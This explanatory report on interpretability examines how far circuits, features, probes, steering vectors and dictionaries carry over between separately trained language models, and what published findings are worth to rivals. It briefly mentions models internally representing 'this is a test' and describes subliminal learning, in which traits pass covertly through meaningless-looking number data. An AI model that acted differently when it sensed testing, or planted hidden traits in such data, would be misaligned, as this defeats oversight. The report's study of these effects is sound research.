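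Different models might develop similar internal structure because developers train them on much of the same internet text, with similar architectures and the same basic task of predicting the next token. But each training run starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*, and a network with billions of weights could in principle do the same task in many different ways.

### Two hypotheses about convergence

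The universality hypothesis comes from research on image-recognition networks. *Zoom in* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) proposed it alongside the claims that networks contain meaningful features and that interpretable circuits connect these features. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a passage from *Zoom in* on what depends on the hypothesis. If its strongest form were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that holds across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If the truth were somewhere in between, some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

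If different models develop the same internal structure, a discovery about one model is useful to the whole industry. Otherwise, most knowledge of a model's internals is useful only to people concerned with that model.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader prediction. They argued that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, even when some learn from images and others from text, because all of this data comes from the same reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence:

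- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training a model on more tasks leaves it fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to reach it.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and this bias may grow with size.

All three imply that the largest and most capable models should be the most alike.

Huh and colleagues also worked out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. For one family of training methods, the similarity that a model assigns to two things *a* and *b* approaches log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))], plus a constant. The fraction measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If cats and whiskers appear together eight times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 8. If photographs and text both record the same events without losing information,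 the fraction is the same for both, so an image model and a language model end up with the same similarities. Real data does lose information, and Huh and colleagues concede that no caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse and that it is hard to see how an image could convey a belief in free speech.

Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 78 vision models. Those that performed well on more tasks represented images more similarly, while the weak ones differed from one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely, but the match reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was a strong match with some noise or a weak one, which depends on how the score works.

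### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can compare two models by running the same inputs through each and checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar, even though they cannot match the models' activations number by number. The score of 0.16 comes from one such method, *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, the method lists the *k* inputs whose activations are closest in each model, then measures the share of entries that the two lists have in common. With *k* = 10, a score of 0.16 means the lists share 1.6 of their 10 entries on average.

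*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, uses all the similarities instead of only the closest. Let *X* be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then *K = XXᵀ* is a table of similarities between every pair of inputs. If *L* is the same table for the other model, the simplest version of the score is

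CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ²* × Σ *Lᵢⱼ²*).

In an invented example, model A represents sentences about a cat, a dog and a car with the numbers 1, 1 and −2, while model B represents them with the pairs (3, 4), (3, 4) and (−6, −8). Both models put the cat and the dog in the same place and the car on the opposite side. Every entry in model B's similarity table is 25 times the matching entry in model A's, so the CKA is 1. Rotating or rescaling a model's activations does not change the score, and the score can be used to compare models of different sizes.

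Model C gives the three sentences the values 1, −2 and 1, which groups the cat with the car. Multiplying its table by model A's entry by entry and adding the products gives 9, and the squares in each table add up to 36, so the CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. If we shuffle model C's labels at random, a third of the shuffles give a score of 1 and the rest give 0.25, for an average of 0.5. So 0.25 is the lowest possible score here and doesn't indicate even slight agreement. With only three sentences, even a perfect score could easily be luck.

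Three inputs are far too few for a real study, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the same problem affects real comparisons. When a model has many neurons relative to the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers. Larger models can therefore look more alike just because they have more neurons and layers.

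To correct this, they shuffle the inputs many times and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the resulting scores exceed. If the original score *s* is above τ, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. For example, if τ is 0.5, an original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance alone would give a neighbour score of about 0.01 in this set-up, so 0.16 is far above chance but also far from a full match. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models for each input, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge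 on local neighbourhoods and not on one overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Whether different models develop the same internal structure is not settled, though the evidence for matching neighbourhoods has held up better than the evidence for matching geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, a measure of geometry, and they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbourhoods and geometry differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models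 are converging to.

Two language models trained on similar text would probably match better than the language and vision models compared in these tests. But a high score only shows that two models group inputs in a similar way. They may still process those inputs differently, just as two students can sort the same problems into the same piles and solve them by different methods. To learn whether a circuit found in one model exists in another, researchers have to compare the models' parts.

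### Looking for the same features

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made one of the strictest comparisons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated most closely with its own.

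Among tens of thousands of neurons, some will correlate by chance. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and subtracted the best correlation they found this way from the original one. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%, compared with about 4% in the small one.

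The neurons that passed usually had a clear role. Some responded to a particular letter, one to text that follows a comma and one to medical writing. Another made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, the range in which most years fall. Universal neurons also matter more than their share suggests. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that these neurons appeared early, that over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints, and that removing them made predictions significantly worse.

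If models that differ only in their random seed share just a few per cent of their neurons, a developer should not expect its model to share many with a rival's. Gurnee and colleagues chose to compare such models because this was the most favourable case for finding shared neurons.

Matching neurons by correlation can overstate or understate how similar two models are. Two neurons that respond to the same inputs may have different effects on later layers. A neuron may also have no counterpart in the other model because that model spreads the same concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this second problem by recovering concepts even when they are spread out this way.

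Sparse autoencoders can give different results even on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the autoencoders' seeds. An algorithm then paired the roughly 32,000 features in one autoencoder with those in the other to maximize the pairs' average similarity. Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation from it. They counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

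The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. For example, both of the original dictionaries had an entry for percentage signs, but only one had a clear entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

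The percentages depend on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. Smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older design all raised the overlap. Earlier studies that used the older design with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common. Features that were active more often were more likely to be shared.

Each of these comparisons used only one model, so differences between models can't explain any of the mismatch. If Anthropic had repeated its extraction of over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet with another random seed, it would presumably have got a partly different list. A rival that looks for one of those features in its own model and fails to find it hasn't learned much, because a second attempt might succeed. The full list is especially unlikely to generalize to other models, since it isn't stable even for one model.

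### Comparing circuits

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges (connections between components) that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 82, they contain 118 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 82/118, or about 0.69.

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, used this measure on three families of open-weight models. They matched features between models by correlated activity, then compared the models' circuits for each task. The tasks included modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113), factual questions and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

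| Circuit overlap in Uddin and colleagues | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Uddin and colleagues summarize their results as 52 to 82% structural similarity on modular arithmetic, but their lowest figure for that task is 68%. The 52% is probably the average for GPT-2 and Llama over all three tasks. The overlap is highest for arithmetic, where there may be few good ways to get the answer, and lowest for pronouns. It is also higher within a model family than between families. If that holds more widely, a developer's findings about one model would apply better to its other models than to a rival's, so the developer could keep more of the value of those findings.

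These numbers should be read with considerable caution. The method leaves out attention heads, which move information between tokens and are central to working out what a pronoun refers to. Its features also miss 15 to 20% of the variation in the activations, and the overlaps have no confidence intervals.

The scores also lack a baseline. They all compare circuits for the same task, so they don't show how much circuits for unrelated tasks would overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured this inside single models, using five open-weight models and six tasks. They first built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the other main component of each layer. When they used one standard method to find the circuits, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. When they used two different methods on the same task, the overlap was only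 0.23. A high overlap may therefore reflect the researchers' method more than the task.

Large components were also shared across tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 points, so these circuits were specific to their tasks. But they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only 3.9% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples, compared with 88.6% for large components. Two models could therefore have a high overlap because both contain general-purpose parts, even if they do the task differently.

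A circuit may not carry over even within one model when the wording of a task changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one of their tasks, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in a particular box. They found a circuit using one version of a task and checked whether it still worked on another, for example one with more objects or a passive sentence instead of an active one.

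They test whether a circuit works by measuring its *faithfulness*. Let *m* be how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. Faithfulness is (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing)), where "nothing" is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

In Qwen, the circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on the question about the eighth object. Across all tasks and models, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs (32%), each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. When each direction is counted separately, the circuits carried over in 172 of 272 cases, or 63%.

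Overlap only weakly predicted which circuits would work. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one and 0.45 for those that worked in neither. High faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit across a mix of arithmetic and box questions, they found one with faithfulness scores of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the model handles the two tasks with different mechanisms. A paper that reports "the circuit" for a task may therefore describe several mechanisms at once, or only the one that its examples triggered.

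A circuit can hardly work better in a different model than it does with different wording in the same model, so these results limit what a rival can expect from a published circuit. The one exception was the task of continuing a repeated sequence, where circuits worked in both directions in all nine comparisons.

### In what sense does a finding carry over?

So far "the same circuit" has meant several things. Trott separates five senses in which a claim about one model might hold for another. The table applies them to a simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token.

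| Sense in Trott | Example of a claim that holds for two models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have a head that looks back at the previous token |
| Positional | The head is about halfway up the stack of layers in both |
| Developmental | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens of training in both |
| Relational | The head supplies another head that continues repeated sequences in both |
| Configurational | The head's weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights in both |

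Trott thinks two circuits need to match only in the functional sense to count as the same, just as different animals can fly with differently built wings. How much work a published finding saves depends on whether the circuits also match in the other senses. A researcher who knows the head's position, for example, can go straight to the right layer instead of searching the whole model.

To test the scheme, Trott looked for these heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, at 16 points during training. The heads formed at nearly the same time in all of them, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves showing how attention to the previous token grew over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models followed more similar curves, as expected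 under the platonic hypothesis. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and models of different sizes had little in common except that the heads tended to be in the middle layers.

This is an easy case, as Trott acknowledges. The component is very simple, all the models come from one family, and the study measured where the heads direct their attention but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Trott thinks findings are most likely to generalize when they concern mechanisms closely tied to predicting the next token. The leading example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. Earlier studies found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads appeared at similar relative depths, formed at similar times and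 worked together with a previous-token head. Researchers usually use repeated sequences to study induction heads, and repeated sequences were the only task in Rai and colleagues' experiments where circuits always carried over.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) makes a similar separation between two code models that different companies trained independently, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It compares them on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For each concept, such as a *for* loop, Wilam wrote prompts that used it in many different ways and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. A second set of prompts used the same word, such as *for*, outside its role in the program, for example inside a comment. The share of neurons that responded to the concept but not to the word alone shows how much circuitry the model has for the concept itself.

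When Wilam ranked the concepts by this share, the two models' rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. But the signal for concepts was strongest in different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both programming languages. The circuits for six basic Python keywords were already large at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen but almost empty until layers 10 to 12 in DeepSeek.

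Wilam concludes that a list of concepts from one model is a useful starting point for another, but that anyone using a technique tied to a particular layer has to find the right layer again in the new model. That seems right, though comparing two models can't show how common such differences are. The measure may also exaggerate the difference between these two. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5 or below -0.5, and a fixed cut-off can pick out different layers in two models because their activations differ in scale. In Qwen's later layers, nearly every neuron passed the cut-off. The similar rankings are harder to dismiss, but a correlation of about 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in rank unexplained.

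### What a published finding is worth to a rival

Separately trained models group many of the same inputs together, have circuitry for many of the same concepts and develop some simple mechanisms at about the same point in training. But the layer where a concept is clearest, the full list of features and the exact set of edges in a circuit mostly differ from model to model.

Rivals who read a published study of one model therefore learn what to look for more reliably than where to find it. They still have to make their own measurements unless they can convert the original tools to fit their model. But knowing what to look for can be most of the value. If Anthropic reports that Claude represents "this is a test" internally, every other developer has good reason to train a probe for the same thing, even though the layer and direction will be different.

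All of this evidence comes from models whose weights researchers could obtain. The largest language model in the circuit comparisons is Llama-70B, most of the others have fewer than 10 billion weights, and several are years old. None of the studies compares the internals of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6. That comparison would require rival developers to share activations, or to run the same tests and pool the results.

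The trends with size do not settle what such a comparison would find. If Huh and colleagues are right, frontier models should be more alike than the models in these studies, and Trott's larger models did develop more in step. But the largest dictionaries in Paulo and Belrose's experiments had the least in common, and developers may train closed models in unusual ways that they keep secret. A developer can check whether a finding from an open-weight model holds in its own model, while outsiders who read a finding about a closed model can only look for it in open-weight models.

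## Can a tool fitted to one model be used on another?

A rival that reads about a feature in someone else's model has to find it again in its own. It could save some of that work by reusing the probe, steering vector or sparse autoencoder built for the first model. Researchers with access to both models can often convert such a tool from one to the other, but they can't copy its numbers directly because separately trained models use different coordinates. Even within one family, activation vectors can differ in length. Gemma-2-2B's have 2,304 numbers at each layer, while Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584.

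### Mapping one model's activations to another's

The usual method is to run the same texts through both models and learn a map between their activations. Let *h_A(x)* and *h_B(x)* be the activations of models A and B on a text *x*. Least squares finds the matrix *M* and the list of numbers *b* that minimize

Σᵢ ‖*h_B(xᵢ)* − *M h_A(xᵢ)* − *b*‖².

In an invented example, two tiny models read film reviews and represent each review with two numbers.

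| Review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short and positive | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Long and neutral | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Long and very positive | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Model A's first number is how positive the review is, *p*, and its second is the review's length, *l*. Model B's first number is *l*, and its second is *p* + *l*. Least squares finds an exact map here, from (*p*, *l*) to (*l*, *p* + *l*), with *b* equal to zero.

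A probe for positivity in model A has the weights (1, 0), so it reads only the first number. On model B, the same probe would measure length. To recover positivity from model B, we subtract its first number from its second, so the converted probe is (−1, 1). A steering vector converts differently. Adding (1, 0) to model A's activations makes the review one unit more positive, and the map converts this vector to (0, 1) in model B. If we added the converted probe (−1, 1) instead, we would also change the length.

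In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply the same two rules to real models. They multiply a steering vector by *M*. For a probe *w*, they fit a second map *N* from model B's activations to model A's and use *Nᵀw*. With thousands of numbers per layer, the fit is never exact, and model B may represent things that model A doesn't.

Fitting the map requires activations from both models. Anyone can get them from an open-weight model, so the developer of a closed model can adapt a probe published for Llama to its own model. But if Anthropic published a probe for Claude, a rival couldn't convert it without Claude's activations on a set of texts, which only Anthropic could supply. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that their mapping method works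 only on open models or when a closed model's provider uses it.

An outsider could not overcome this by estimating Claude's activations from Llama's, even if Anthropic released the map. The map would calculate the estimate entirely from Llama's activations, so the estimate could not reveal anything Claude did differently on that text.

### How well transferred tools work

Tools transfer most easily between a small and a large model from the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models. Probes transferred best. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M itself.

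Steering vectors were less reliable. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make Gemma reply in a particular language. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed in the receiving model, and for others it hardly worked. The transferred vectors tended to work better for more common languages.

Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders transferred worst. To use a smaller model's dictionary on a larger model, Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations down, applied the dictionary and mapped the result back up. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B this way left up to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained. One reason is that the activations have to pass through the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, which can't cover all 3,584 dimensions of the larger one. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list,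 transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) had more success with steering in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, a vector from Gemma-2-2B shifted Gemma-2-9B's answers much as a vector computed in the larger model did. They note that Oozeer and colleagues, who studied the same question that year, mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones.

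Rivals' models usually come from different families, and transferring tools between families is a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which three companies developed separately. They used 12,800 ordinary texts to fit maps in both directions between each pair of models, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment.

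A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. If the receiving model's own probe scores 0.97 and the transferred one scores 0.90, the transferred probe keeps (0.90 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5), or 85%, of the performance above chance. In the experiments, transferred probes kept 81 to 91%. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the matching probe in 11 of 12 comparisons.

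This is good evidence that probes can move between model families, at least for two broad concepts. The difference between probes and steering vectors is less certain, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than ordinary text, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

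A published probe may not make a good steering vector even in its original model. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations on true and false answers. So a developer that publishes a way to detect something may not have given away a good way to control it.

Sudakov and colleagues tested more models on a harder task, fitting maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most earlier methods match each layer to one layer in the other model, usually at the same relative depth. Their method builds each layer from a mixture of the other model's layers, weighted according to the input. Limiting the mixture to a single layer made the maps much worse, which fits the earlier evidence that models develop similar concepts at different depths.

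They then used the maps to apply one model's hallucination probe to another model's activations. On trivia questions, the average score was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the models' relative sizes, where guessing would again score 0.5. This was the best of the methods they compared, but it is too low to rely on for catching false answers. Hallucinations may simply be harder to detect than sentiment.

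A transferred tool may work but be no better than one fitted directly to the second model. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) transferred steering vectors that affect how a model uses software tools, from a small model to a larger one in each of three families. In steering to increase the behaviour, in one family the transferred vector had a larger effect than one estimated directly in the larger model, and in the other two it had a smaller effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, a control vector made from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one, so a strong effect alone doesn't show that the transfer carried the right information.

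### Translating without paired texts

These maps all require running the same texts through both models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement for *embedding models*, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, mainly for use in search. Its method, vec2vec, translates a collection of vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without needing the original texts or the ability to query the unknown model.

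Without matched examples, vec2vec has to rely on the overall shape of the two collections. It trains a translator to meet several conditions at once:

- A second network, trained to spot translated vectors, should not be able to tell them from real ones.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- Two texts that were close together before translation should still be close afterwards.

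Jha and colleagues tested whether a vector translated from one text model's space into another's was closer to the correct text's vector than to any of 8,191 others. Across 20 ordered pairs of models, the correct vector was the closest 82 to 100% of the time, even though the translator was never given vectors for the same text from both models.

It also failed in several ways. Translation into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, found the right match at most 35% of the time. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, accuracy fell to 1% for some pairs of models. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models but only 1% with 10,000.

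Vec2vec removes the need for matched texts, but it still requires access to tens of thousands of vectors from the unknown model. These are easy to get from a closed embedding model, because the provider sells them. A closed chatbot returns only text, so outsiders can't use vec2vec to read its internal vectors.

If a file of Claude's activations leaked, a rival might be able to use the method to build a map even without the texts. This is speculative, because the main experiments used embedding models with fewer than 300 million weights, and the activations in the middle of a large chatbot may be harder to translate.

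### Models that share a base

Developers often make a new model by *fine-tuning* an existing one, training it further on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts with the original's coordinates and usually keeps many of them, so tools fitted to the original often work on it without a map between the two.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) tests this on Dream-7B, a model that generates text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained directly on that version, except at the deepest of the six layers tested.

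Tools can also keep working after developers remove many of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), Google's published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations unexplained. After a pruning method called Wanda removed half of the weights, the unexplained share rose to 2.4%. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7%.

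*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a published Gemma dictionary to measure how far fine-tuning changes a model's features. This method can miss features that first appear during fine-tuning, because a dictionary fitted to the base model has no entries for them. A developer that reuses old tools on a new version could therefore overlook the new features it most needs to find.

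A company that builds its product on Llama can use many of the tools that others have published for Llama. Similarly, the developer of a closed model may be able to reuse its in-house tools on later versions with the same base. This makes model-specific tools worth more to their owner than if every update made them useless.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

A model can also pass traits to another model with the same base through data that looks meaningless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they prompted a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably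 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but largely only when the teacher and student had the same base.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, slightly changing which numbers the teacher writes, and that a student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

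A vector that means "cats" in one model also means "cats" in a copy of that model. In a different model, the same vector may represent something else or nothing. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait and asking it to predict numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait. Steering made OLMo's predictions worse.

A shared base helps a lot but isn't strictly required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They measured how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how much that probability had risen in those cases.

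| Teacher and student in Tang and colleagues | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

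Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance. But the models are small, and most have 160 million weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student answered with cats 57 to 80% of the time. A Llama student did so a few per cent of the time, up from 0 of 1,000 answers before training.

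Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. Tang and colleagues also produced it in Pythia by training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

A closed model's outputs can apparently carry traces of its internals, but training on those outputs passes the traces mainly to copies of the same model. A rival that trained its own model on number sequences from the closed model would get little of the trait they carry. This protection seems specific to data like number sequences, since other studies have found that traits can pass between model families through ordinary text.

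### Is transferring a tool cheaper than refitting it?

Transferring a single probe or steering vector between models usually takes much more work than refitting it on the receiving model. A probe for one layer of Gemma-2-9B has about 3,600 parameters, whereas a map to that layer from Gemma-2-2B has about 8.3 million. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens of text to fit their maps, but computed one of their steering vectors from 256 prompts. Anyone with access to the receiving model and a few hundred labelled examples can therefore refit the tool without a map.

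The comparison changes when one map is used for many tools. Suppose a map costs *m*, converting each tool costs *a*, and refitting each tool costs *r*. Transferring *k* tools is cheaper when *m* + *ka* < *kr*, or *k* > *m* / (*r* − *a*). If the map costs as much as refitting 20 probes, and converting a probe costs a tenth as much as refitting it, transfer is cheaper for 23 or more probes. Transfer can also help when labelled examples are scarce, because fitting the map requires no labels.

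Dictionaries take much more computation to train, so reusing one can save more. Chen and colleagues converted a dictionary from Pythia-70M and used it as the starting point for training one on Pythia-160M. The new dictionary took 30 to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variation in the larger model's activations, including the computation used to fit the map. For small dictionaries, fitting the map took more computation than it saved.

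That estimate leaves out the computation used to train the original dictionary, which is reasonable for a rival that downloads it free, and the computation needed to run the models and collect activations. Taken at face value, it means that adapting a published dictionary takes 50 to 70% as much computation as training a new one. This is close to the 51 to 75% that managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues most often gave as the cost of duplicating a typical unpatented process. A rival could not fit the map for a dictionary fitted to Claude, so it would have to train its own from scratch.

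## How quickly do published findings about closed models spread?

Rivals can read Anthropic's papers and build the same kinds of tools for their own models. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is an example with an unusually clear public record for a finding about a closed model. Anthropic developed the method on Claude models and published it on 6 July 2026. By then, a Google DeepMind researcher and two junior colleagues had repeated many of the experiments on an open-weight model. In October, Anthropic released a better version of the lens that used an idea from outside the company.

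### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its last layer's activations by a fixed table of numbers called the *unembedding matrix*, *W_U*. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's activations by the same matrix. This often produces nonsense in early layers, because later layers change how the model represents information. The J-lens estimates the effect of those later layers before multiplying by the matrix.

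Suppose researchers slightly change *h_ℓ,t*, the activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text. This can affect the last layer's activations at that position and at every later position *t′*. A table of gradients called a Jacobian gives the size of each effect. The table differs from one text to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

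*J_ℓ* = E[∂*h_final,t′* / ∂*h_ℓ,t*], for all *t′* ≥ *t*.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(*h_ℓ*) = softmax(*W_U* · norm(*J_ℓ h_ℓ*)).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The formula ranks every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the top few. If *J_ℓ* left the activations unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

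Suppose a model's middle layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and we want the score for "spider". In three texts, raising *a* by 1 changes that score by 2, −2 and 0, while raising *b* by 1 changes it by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The lens uses the average changes, which are 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*. The effect of *a* depends on the context and cancels out in the average, so *a* adds nothing to the lens's score. For the activations (5, 3), the lens gives a score of 0 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 3 before rescaling.

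An older tool, the *tuned lens*, also uses one map per layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. This makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of a planet the text did not name, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from well before the middle of the model onwards.

### The main finding

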